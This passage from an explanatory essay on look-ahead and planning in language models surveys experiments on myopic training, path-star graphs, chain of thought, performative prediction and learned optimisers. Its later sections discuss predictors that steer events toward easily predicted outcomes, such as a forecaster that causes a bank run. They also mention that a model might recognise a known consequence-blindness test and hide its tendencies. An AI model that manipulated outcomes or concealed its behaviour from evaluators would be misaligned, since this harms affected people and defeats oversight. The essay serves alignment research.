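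Wu and colleagues took eight models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each one further, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with model size, and they describe it as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But all the models had already gone through ordinary training, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of undoing that, which might be greater for large models. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't measure preparation over longer stretches.

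An informal trial at Conjecture, described by janus, blocked the same signal and also found that this hurt performance more in larger models. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for the ordinary and modified designs, which makes it less likely that poor settings caused the difference. They published no figures, so we can't compare the size of the effect with the gap in Pythia. Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that larger models prepare more, but how much more is uncertain.

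*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports breadcrumbs as the main reason probes can predict later tokens. It compared how much each feature in Gemma 2 resulted from pre-caching with how much it helped a simple probe predict tokens up to five places ahead. At every distance, features that resulted more from pre-caching tended to help the probe less than features that served the present prediction. Gemma 2 may still prepare for later tokens, but such a probe mainly detects other features.

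Pre-caching also differs from look-ahead. In the sine task, the network stores a result that might be useful later, without working out any possible future. Conversely, a myopically trained model could still learn to infer "accountant" in order to choose "an". The size of the myopia gap therefore doesn't establish whether a network looks ahead. Pre-caching isn't a form of steering either, because it changes what the network stores for its later predictions, not the text it has to predict.

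### How far ahead

The look-ahead in these experiments covers only short distances. The noun in the article task comes one token after the article. The rhymes come about eight tokens after the line break, and only Haiku showed much sign of writing a whole line towards one. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from a large mixed collection, and the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequencies. Couplets are unusual because the first line reveals so much about a particular later word.

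How far ahead a network looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations contain about its later output. In models that had learned an artificial grammar, the activations mostly contained information about the next few tokens. In models that had learned to find paths, they contained a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead. This is evidence that the models represent later steps, but not that they use them to choose earlier ones. Next-token training can also fail badly on path-finding.

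The patching results establish that Leela uses the third half-move, and the experiment with the piece heads suggests that it also uses some of what follows. In the pawn ending that begins with b6, White gets a queen on the ninth half-move. Nobody has yet traced look-ahead of that length inside a predictor, let alone anything like an engineer's plan for a months-long project.

These distances are best read as lower limits on what networks can do. The largest model in the couplet studies had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in the more detailed study of Qwen-3's features had 14 billion. Researchers also chose tasks where they knew what to look for, such as a rhyme, a noun or the best next move. A long plan may have no such marker. Hanna and Ameisen make this point about hidden goals, which might influence much of what a model writes without producing a telltale word. They suggest starting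 from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation, and tracing its causes back through the network, but note that few researchers have tried this.

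## Where look-ahead in a single pass fails, and planning written out as text

Training a network to predict can produce look-ahead over short distances, but doesn't always. On some simple problems where accurate prediction requires look-ahead, the network still guesses after ordinary training.

### The path-star task

Nagarajan and Bachmann designed the path-star task to demonstrate this failure. A path-star graph has a start node from which several branches of equal length lead outwards and never meet. The network reads a list of all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the last node on one of the branches. It then has to write the path from start to goal. For example, three branches might lead out of node 20:

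- 20 → 7 → 31 → 4
- 20 → 15 → 2 → 48
- 20 → 9 → 26 → 33

If the goal is 48, the answer is 20, 15, 2, 48. The path doesn't branch after 15, so only the 15 is hard to predict. Node 20 leads to nodes 7, 15 and 9, and nothing about those nodes themselves shows which one is right.

Stored evaluations don't help, because the numbers are random and every graph is new. The network could look ahead by following each branch outwards to see which one reaches 48 or, more simply, by working backwards from 48 to 2 and from 2 to 15, which is next to the start.

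During next-token training, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens as input, regardless of its own predictions. When it learns to predict the 2, its input already contains the 15, so it only has to look up the connection that starts at 15. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut correctly predicts every node after the first without using the goal. Once the network has learned it, those nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer train the network to trace the path back from the goal.

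The first node still provides a training signal, but a weak one. To predict it, the network has to combine several lookups, and one wrong lookup usually makes the prediction wrong. Suppose there are four lookups, and training has to find the right operation for each from ten candidates. Only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the correct node, and a combination with three correct lookups does no better than guessing. Nagarajan and Bachmann prove that if partly correct combinations don't improve predictions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

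The researchers tested a small transformer, a pretrained version of GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design. All three learned to reproduce their 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as a random guess would, which is half the time with two branches and a fifth with five. When given a wrong first node, they nearly always followed that branch to its end, as we would expect if they had learned the shortcut.

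Average accuracy can hide this failure. With five branches and four nodes after the start, a network that guesses the first node and looks up the rest gets 80% of the nodes right. Its loss is 1.61 nats on the first node and close to zero on the others. Predicting these paths accurately would require looking ahead, but training did not produce an accurate predictor.

### Which changes make the task learnable

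Nagarajan and Bachmann found two changes that helped. The first was to have the network write the path backwards from the goal, so that finding each node takes a single lookup. Even small networks then learned the task from scratch. The second was "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with a dummy token. This makes the shortcut impossible, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. It worked for some of the easier graphs, but usually the networks couldn't even fit their training data.

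Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the original failure and found that removing the shortcut isn't enough. Networks trained to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to look up, failed in all 11 trials for every number of branches from two to five. The shortcut prevents learning by using up the training signal from the later nodes, which the network needs to learn how the nodes connect into a path.

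A year later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) posed a more serious challenge to the original conclusion by showing that small changes to the data make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change is to pick the goal from anywhere along a branch, not just its end. The network only has to recognise a goal next to the start, needs one lookup for a goal one node further on, and so on. It can learn the easy cases first and extend the method to harder ones. Mixing branches of different lengths works for the same reason. The shortcut is still available in both versions, so it can't be the whole explanation for the failure.

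Frydenlund's methods all stopped working as the graphs grew. He also argues that the difficulty is reassembling a branch from shuffled connections, not planning. In one test, networks had to match the first node of each branch with its last before answering. This matching involves no choice between branches, and the networks solved the task in only 4 of 80 training runs. But look-ahead here requires following a branch to its end before writing the first step, so this is still a failure of look-ahead.

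Another remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two branches of five nodes. With half a million training examples, networks that also predicted the token after next reached 100% accuracy, while networks trained the ordinary way stayed at 50%. The extra prediction is needed only in training, and the finished network still writes one token at a time.

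Huang and colleagues prove why this works for a very small transformer. Predicting the token after next trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then step backward from it. The method also helped with 3-SAT, where the network must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 28% when the network was trained to predict one extra token, and to 87% with six. In Countdown, where given numbers must be combined to reach a total, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

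*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several methods of predicting extra tokens failed on some path-star graphs, while training a network to predict its own next internal state succeeded on all the graphs tested. These remedies all make the objective less myopic by training the network on more than the next token. On this task, at least, a strictly next-token objective makes look-ahead harder to learn.

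It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary text. Nagarajan and Bachmann suggest, without testing it, that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve conflicts using what came before but never to plan a backstory before introducing a conflict. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much smaller in complex tasks, and ordinary text, like his modified data, contains problems of many lengths. The failure seems most likely to persist for problems that occur only in long, difficult forms.

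### Searching larger graphs

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether better training data would teach a transformer to search more varied graphs. The network reads a graph of one-way connections with no loops and has to name the next node on a route from the start to the goal. In graphs with randomly placed connections, one or two steps of look-ahead are usually enough, and networks trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. The researchers therefore built a training set in which every distance was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes, a six-layer transformer solved new graphs almost perfectly.

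Saparov and colleagues then worked out how the trained network did it by altering its attention weights and inputs to see which ones affected the answer. For every node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the network has recorded that node 2 is reachable from node 15 and node 48 from node 2, the next layer can record that node 48 is reachable from node 15. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps. This is look-ahead, but the network extends all the sets in parallel rather than following one route at a time.

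As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell to almost zero. Bigger networks didn't clearly need less training. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce reliable search, though they don't rule it out for much larger models. Their main networks could use the whole input at every position, whereas an ordinary language model can use only the preceding tokens.

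The training data can determine whether a network learns to search. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can check whether nodes are connected in graphs where the shortest route between any two connected nodes is at most 3^L steps. If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns a correct method. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a crude rule based on how many connections each node has. Removing those graphs from the training data led ordinary transformers to learn the correct method too.

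Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested much larger models on path-star graphs, training each on branches of a single length and asking only for the first node. A tiny transformer learned the task for branches with up to three nodes after the start, as in the example with node 48. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed up to five such nodes. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March 2026 model, managed seven with its written reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in its input. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so seven is a lower limit on what it could learn. The standard for passing was lenient, since a model only needed accuracy detectably above chance for at least one number of branches.

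The tiny transformer's limit is consistent with the earlier failures, which included branches of only four nodes. However, the models have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but models trained on branches of five could handle those lengths. Xu and colleagues note that small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs have managed at least 15 steps in a single pass.

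### The limit set by the number of layers

Even with ideal training, the number of layers limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so a transformer with 50 layers can carry out only 50 stages in sequence. A longer input allows more work within each stage but doesn't add stages.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without written steps in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates, including majority-vote gates, that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes directed connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route of one-way connections leads from one node of a graph to another. If so, no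 transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in a single pass for graphs of every size.

Written intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, get around this limit because each pass can continue from what the model has already written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve. In effect, each written token can record the output of one gate. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision and internal vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

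Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a given number of chain-of-thought steps adds to what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input, L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n, and NL is a related class whose hardest problems include directed connectivity.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve | Directed connectivity |
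|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | No, unless NL = TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L | No, unless NL = L |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and possibly more | Not settled |
| About n² | Includes a standard way of searching a graph | Yes |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Yes |

These results let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design, while the negative results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove limits on multi-layer transformers without relying on such conjectures.

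The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they imply little about small problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can decide connectivity for every graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes, so 30 layers are enough for 32 nodes and 40 layers for 1,024. The depth limit therefore can't explain why large models fail on path-star graphs with only 13 nodes. The theorems also prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

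### Planning in the written working

Developers train current reasoning models by reinforcement learning as well as prediction, and these models write out long reasoning before they answer. Much of their planning could therefore happen in that text, with little look-ahead in any single pass.

In the path-star task, a model that must name the first node immediately has to trace the whole branch internally. If it can write first, it can note that 48 comes after 2, that 2 comes after 15 and that 15 comes after 20. Each note takes one lookup, and together the notes give the right first step. A model can therefore write out a plan even though no single prediction looks more than one step along the path.

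Xu and colleagues tested this by training models to write out the path backwards before answering. The models solved graphs that needed 20 steps of look-ahead after only 20 training updates, whereas the best fine-tuned models had learned only five steps without writing. On this task, the models clearly do the computation in the written steps. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Emmons and others, which suggests that when a model needs written reasoning to succeed, that reasoning tends to reflect how it reached the answer. If a model could solve the problem without writing, its written reasoning might have little to do with how it reached the answer.

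Training can also move some planning from the text into the network. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues taught a small transformer to write out the steps, then gradually removed them during training. It ended up solving two-branch graphs of up to six steps in a single pass, twice the length it had managed when it learned by itself. The method didn't extend well to more complex graphs.

The main objection to treating each step as short-sighted is that the model has to choose which steps to write. Saparov and colleagues point out that even a model that writes its route one step at a time may have to search within a single pass to be sure of avoiding a wrong turn.

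A model can avoid this by searching systematically, trying one option and going back to try the next if it leads nowhere. Each step follows a simple rule, but the working can become impossibly long. If a problem takes 20 moves with three options each, there are about 3.5 billion sequences to try. To keep the working short, the model needs a way to tell which options are promising. This could be look-ahead or a stored evaluation, like the learned estimates that guide AlphaGo's search.

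Experiments confirm that networks able to write out steps don't necessarily write useful ones. Frydenlund let networks write the nodes on the correct branch in any order before giving the path. Writing them backwards from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the networks didn't learn this order unless training specified it. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a written systematic search, a task that needed only a few layers however large the graph was. The networks still had more trouble as the graphs grew, and making the networks bigger didn't help.

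In both experiments, and in the one where models wrote paths backwards, the networks learned from examples that researchers had prepared. Reinforcement learning could also teach reasoning models useful steps that prediction alone would miss. The experiments don't show how much foresight goes into choosing those steps.

Whether a predictor can plan in writing depends on when it makes its prediction. When a network trains on a bare record of the pawn ending, it has only a single pass in which to predict b6. A trained reasoning model asked to predict the same move can write out the whole line before giving a probability. Its prediction may depend on nine half-moves of look-ahead even if no single pass looks more than one or two ahead.

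## Planning in order to predict, and steering what happens

A predictor that works through nine half-moves to assign a probability to b6 is using possible later moves as evidence about the present one. It gains nothing by making those later moves more likely, because the game has already been recorded. But if its output affected what came next, and training took the results into account, it could use the same look-ahead to steer what happens. A small model helps distinguish the two cases.

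### A predictor with three parts

In the comment under janus's post that explains how limited capacity forces trade-offs, Caspar Oesterheld imagines training data made up of triplets (x, z₁, z₂). In chess, x could be the position, z₁ White's move and z₂ Black's reply. The model predicts z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁:

y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The encoder f turns x into an internal summary y, which both g₁ and g₂ use. Both predictions require interpreting x, so sharing the encoder avoids repeating that work. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the loss on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the loss on z₂. g₂ predicts z₂ using the true z₁ from the data, whatever g₁ predicted.

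The loss on z₂ never adjusts g₁, so g₁ has a myopic objective, and training won't push it to help g₂. Its computation need not be myopic, though, because training will push g₁ to work out Black's reply if that helps to predict White's move.

Oesterheld illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Let x be 10, z₁ the tenth number (55) and z₂ the eleventh (89). Suppose g₁ can compute these numbers but g₂ is too small to. Then g₁ could hide the ninth number, 34, in the decimal places by predicting 55.0000000000034, and g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't reward this trick, because g₂ receives the true value, 55, without the extra decimals. Even if g₂ received g₁'s output, those decimals would make g₁'s own prediction slightly worse, and training would remove them.

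The encoder is different because both losses adjust it. Suppose x contains two independent coin flips, a and b, and y has room for only one of them. z₁ agrees with a 90% of the time, while z₂ always equals b. Passing on a would reduce the loss on z₁ from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, while passing on b would reduce the loss on z₂ from 1 bit to zero. The best encoder therefore passes on b, and the loss on z₁ stays at 1 bit.

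This sacrifice makes g₁'s prediction less well informed, but it isn't steering, because g₁ doesn't favour the value of z₁ that would make z₂ easier to predict. Without a, the correct probability for each value of z₁ is 50%, and g₁ assigns that probability.

In a transformer, the same layers serve as all three parts. Wu and colleagues write the training signal as a sum over pairs of positions i and j, where j is either the same as i or later. Each term measures how the processing at position i affects the loss at position j. The terms where j is later than i produce the encoder's trade-off. No term measures how the prediction at i affects the text at j, because the text is fixed.

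### A numerical example of steering

Let z₁ be 0 or 1 with equal chance. After a 0, z₂ is always 0, and after a 1 it is a fair coin flip. If the model gives z₁ = 0 a probability of q, its average loss on z₁ in bits is

−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. The average loss on z₂ is half a bit whatever q is, because half the records start with a 1.

Now suppose the model draws its own z₁, with probability q of a 0, and something in the world responds with a new z₂. The average loss on z₂ becomes 1 − q. If training still compares q with the data but adds this new loss, it minimises

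−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q) + (1 − q)

The best q is now about 0.656. The model steers toward a 0 by overstating its chance, because a 0 makes the next prediction easy.

| How training measures the loss on z₂ | Best q | Loss on z₁ (bits) | Loss on z₂ (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded z₂, after the recorded z₁ | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| Recorded z₂, after the model's own z₁ | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 1.811 |
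| New z₂, produced in response to the model's own z₁ | 0.656 | 1.074 | 0.344 | 1.418 |

The middle row shows that feeding a model its own output isn't enough for training to reward this kind of steering. The recorded z₂ followed from the recorded z₁, so the model can't make z₂ easier to predict by drawing a different z₁, and it loses the information that the true z₁ would have given. Training with the output fed back can still reward something like the Fibonacci trick, because the loss on z₂ reaches f. Oesterheld points out that training could then lead f to make g₁ do calculations useful to g₂.

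The result in the last row also requires the loss on z₂ to adjust whatever sets q. If it adjusts only g₂, q stays at 0.5. So training favors steering when the output changes later events and the resulting loss is used to adjust the part that chose the output.

When both conditions hold, a little steering lowers the total loss. Raising q from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.0003 bits to the loss on z₁ but takes 0.01 bits off the loss on z₂. The incentive to steer also grows with the amount of later text it affects. If a 1 led to ten coin flips instead of one, the best q would be about 0.93.

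### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Some predictions affect the events they predict. Suppose a shop forecasts that it will sell 100 loaves, so it orders only 100, although customers would have bought 200. It sells all 100, and the forecast looks perfect. Alignment researchers often discuss this danger through a short story about a forecasting machine that is built only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world.

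Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This is guaranteed only if the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, most work on scoring rules assumes this, and McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956.

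Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run then becomes

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three announcements, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the probability that results from making them. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point*. But none of the three gives the lowest log loss.

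| Announced probability | Real probability after the announcement | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.30 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The announcement that scores best is about 97%, which slightly exaggerates the danger but makes a run nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. A forecaster that optimized only its score and accounted for its own influence would cause the run.

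Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero or one. As with the 0.51 in the coin example, a small error near an accurate forecast barely lowers the score, while the small shift in events it causes can raise the score noticeably. They also prove an upper limit on the error, which gets smaller as the forecast's influence does. In simulations with another common scoring rule, forecasts were often off by more than 5% to 10%.

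*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in its model. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design rules whose best forecasts are as close as we like to a fixed point, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They also show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, so we can't rely on a better scoring rule to solve the problem for language models.

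All this assumes a forecaster that maximises its score while taking full account of its influence, and ordinary training doesn't work that way. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly collects the outcomes of its past announcements and retrains its AI on them as fixed data. Each round moves the forecast to the real probability that the last forecast produced. A forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Neither moves to 97%, because no round rewards the AI for influencing readers.

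Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of retraining and several related methods lead to fixed points or close to them. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that training also leads to fixed points when a stop-gradient makes it treat the outcome as a constant, so that it ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

A consequence-blind predictor can therefore still make a self-fulfilling prediction. Retraining that starts from 70% leaves the bank with a 90% chance of a run, although no part of the process aimed at one. Consequence-blindness removes the incentive to choose the more predictable future, but the forecast may still do harm.

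### Training on text that models wrote

Text written by language models creates a similar loop when developers use it as training data. janus expects the share of such text to grow but leaves open what effect it will have. One reader objected that predicting another model's text involves no loop.

The objection is right about the incentive within a single training run. If an earlier model wrote the file, the new model's predictions can't alter it, and overstating an easy token still increases the loss. The difficulty arises when a model in effect predicts itself. Suppose the model in the coin example also writes its next training file. If it predicts a 0 with probability q, it also writes a 0 with frequency q, so every value of q is accurate. Retraining on the file as fixed data favors no value of q, and q drifts with chance variations in the samples. A model that took account of its influence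 would set q to 0 or 1, because it could then predict its own writing perfectly.

According to janus, removing model-written text from the data wouldn't settle the matter. As a model generates a long text, the text drifts away from human writing, and the model may recognise that it is continuing its own output. One could instead deliberately include more model-written text to shape what a model expects models to write, but the model might still conclude that it differs from the models in the data.

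### How the training method can reveal an incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning systems exploit their influence on their own data. They call a change in the data *auto-induced* if the system's behaviour caused it. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

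One test is a pure prediction task. At each step, the system predicts two random numbers that average zero, and training penalises the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected error at that step. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but reduces the error later.

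The other test is a game in which the system plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating loses the system half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. A system that always cooperates averages zero points per step, and one that always defects averages minus half a point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero, so the objective included only the present reward. If the system ignores the future, as intended, it should defect.

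Standard training methods nearly always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, however, the systems often sacrificed present performance for future performance. Each copy still learned only from the present step, but the selection favoured copies that had made their own later steps easier.

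The selection had this effect even when it took place after every step, which left no long period over which to reward investment. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so cooperators tend to receive the reward for earlier cooperation.

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, showed the same problem without any selection. Since the system usually repeats its last choice, cooperation usually earns zero and defection usually earns minus half a point. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, even though its objective counted only the present reward.

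They also simulated a news service that learns to predict which articles users will click. In the simulation, showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, systems trained this way caused more change than systems trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less change when it was lower.

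Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the copies between separate environments, so that one copy's investment benefits another. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These systems were very small and their environments were built to contain the incentive, so we can't infer from the results how often large predictors steer. The results do show that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a system responds to its own influence. Developers would add a similar kind of selection if they trained several predictors and kept the ones that were most accurate with live users.

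### Reinforcement learning on whole outputs

Developers now follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning, which satisfies both conditions for steering. It rewards or penalises whole outputs, so training can reinforce an early token for what it makes possible later.

Suppose we reward the model in the coin example for making z₂ easy to predict, and stop comparing z₁ with the data. The best q is then 1. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original predictor, which works like the pull towards human habit in the chess experiments of Jacob and colleagues. If λ is the weight on this penalty, and loss and divergence are both in nats, the best odds of a 0 against a 1 are 2^(1/λ), or 2 to 1 when λ is 1 and 1,024 to 1 when λ is 0.1.

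Selecting outputs can have the same effect without reinforcement learning. Suppose the original model writes many sequences, half starting with 0 and half with 1, and raters keep all of the first group but only half of the second. Two-thirds of the remaining sequences start with 0, so a new model trained to predict them gives 0 a probability of two-thirds. After ten rounds, the odds favor 0 by 1,024 to 1. Each round of training is ordinary prediction on a fixed dataset. The preference for easier futures comes from the raters' selection, and an accurate predictor reproduces it.

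In practice, developers reward models for correct proofs, working programs and helpful answers, where some steering is desirable. A model writing a proof should choose its first step because it leads to the conclusion, even if few writers would have begun that way.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes inside the network. One commenter on an early experiment argued that a language model predicting the next token already computes features that amount to predictions about later tokens, and that reinforcement learning mostly uses these features to obtain reward. On this view, the network can start steering without gaining a new ability to look ahead. If the rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from the prediction stage, they would be an example of features it could use.

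### Looking for steering in language models

The two researchers who debated "a" and "an" with a reader in 2022 ran the experiment. They gave language models more than 1,000 prompts, each asking the model to pick one of two answers, labelled A and B, with equal probability. One answer was abusive or false, and the other was harmless. They then compared the probabilities the models gave the two letters. Because the letters themselves are neutral, the researchers expected a bias only if a model anticipated the text it would have to write afterwards.

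They tested four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Three clearly favoured the letter of the harmless answer. The original GPT-3 models, trained only to predict text, were close to even. The InstructGPT models were also close to even when both answers were harmless or both were abusive.

The researchers first took this as evidence of non-myopic behaviour but later withdrew that reading. The text of both answers was already in the prompt, so a model could have learned to avoid tokens that appear next to abusive text. It wouldn't have to consider what it would write after the letter.

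The result also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. After the experiment, OpenAI explained that it had trained most of the models in question to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that raters had given the highest score. The coin example shows how such selection can produce a bias without any reward for steering. The 1,000 prompts combined only about 32 sets of answers with about 25 templates, so the results are less certain than the number of prompts suggests.

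The researchers planned a follow-up comparing prompts that need only a letter with prompts that lead the model to write out the whole answer. If the bias was stronger in the second group, it would be more likely that the text still to come causes the bias.

A commenter questioned whether even that would show anything about myopia. Suppose the prompt states that the AI in a dialogue never says anything offensive. An accurate predictor will avoid a neutral letter that leads to an insult, because such a letter is unlikely in that dialogue. We could train a second model to imitate this one without the prompt, and a third by reinforcement learning to avoid insults. All three would show the same bias against such letters, and the commenter saw no reason to call only one of them non-myopic. The researchers replied that the training and the missing prompt make the difference. But this means the bias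 alone can't establish non-myopia, and the evidence comes largely from knowing how developers trained the model.

The researchers also suggested a test for models trained only to predict. Suppose "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data and is followed once by a strange string of symbols and then a very long row of a's. An accurate predictor gives the strange string a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "this". A steering model would give it more, because the row of a's is so easy to predict. If the row saved 300 nats compared with ordinary text, and training had added the later loss as in the coin example, the best probability would be about 99.7%. So even a weak tendency to steer might be visible, although suitable strings would be hard to find in a huge collection of text.

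*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving language models the cooperation game that Krueger and colleagues used. The main difficulty is telling the model what its goal is, because the game was designed to test learning methods, not finished models. If a prompt states the goal, the result may depend heavily on the wording. The post's preferred method is to train the model further in the game, with rewards that count only the present step. If the model still cooperated with its future self, that would be cause for serious concern. However, the original paper is probably in the training data, so a sufficiently capable model might recognise the game and hide its tendencies.

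Another problem with most such tests is that the model may only be simulating someone who cares about consequences. In the cooperation game, a model that imitates a far-sighted player makes the same moves as one that cooperates to earn itself later rewards.

An imitator's choices should change with the person it is imitating, while a steering predictor should favour easily predicted text whoever the supposed writer is. The test with the row of a's helps to tell them apart because hardly any human writer would have a reason to produce one. Two other tests were suggested in the discussion under the post. One is to look for behaviour that persists across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. The other is to set the game in an invented language, far enough from the training data that simple imitation is unlikely to carry over. Even then, a model might have learned a general idea of how a patient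 player behaves and apply it to the new game.

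## Whether a planner inside a predictor acquires aims of its own

Training on fixed text doesn't reward steering, but a network could still plan for a purpose that isn't part of its loss function, as long as its predictions were accurate. If a predictor of chess masters does work through the captures and the race to a8, it is planning on White's behalf. The safety worry requires that the network also plan for an aim of its own.

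### Learned optimisers

Much of the vocabulary for this step comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A training method is an optimiser because it searches possible parameters for those that give a low loss, but the network it produces usually isn't one. For example, training selects an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph.

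Training could, however, produce a network that runs its own search. The training method would then be the *base optimiser* and the network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explains that "mesa" is Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta". He calls the objective that the network pursues the *mesa-objective*. The *inner alignment problem* is how to make that objective match the loss function.

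Under the 2019 definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, and represents that objective explicitly. A chess predictor could meet this definition by trying out moves for White and ranking them by whether White gets a queen. The objective of its search would then be White's success, even though training rewards accurate probabilities.

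Under a literal reading of the definition, this predictor contains a learned optimiser whose objective differs from the loss function. Yet it is working as intended, because its search has to optimise for White's success in order to predict White's moves. A mismatch between the two objectives therefore isn't dangerous in itself. We also don't know whether existing networks meet the definition. Leela's policy network uses information about a later move, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play.

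### Search as a tool and search in control

The search's place in the network matters more. In one design, the network uses the search as a tool. It reads the game record, infers who is to move and what that player wants, and passes the problem to a planner, which returns b6. Another part of the network uses that answer as one piece of evidence among several. It estimates how often players of this strength find such moves, and gives b6 a probability of 0.7 for strong players or 0.1 for beginners.

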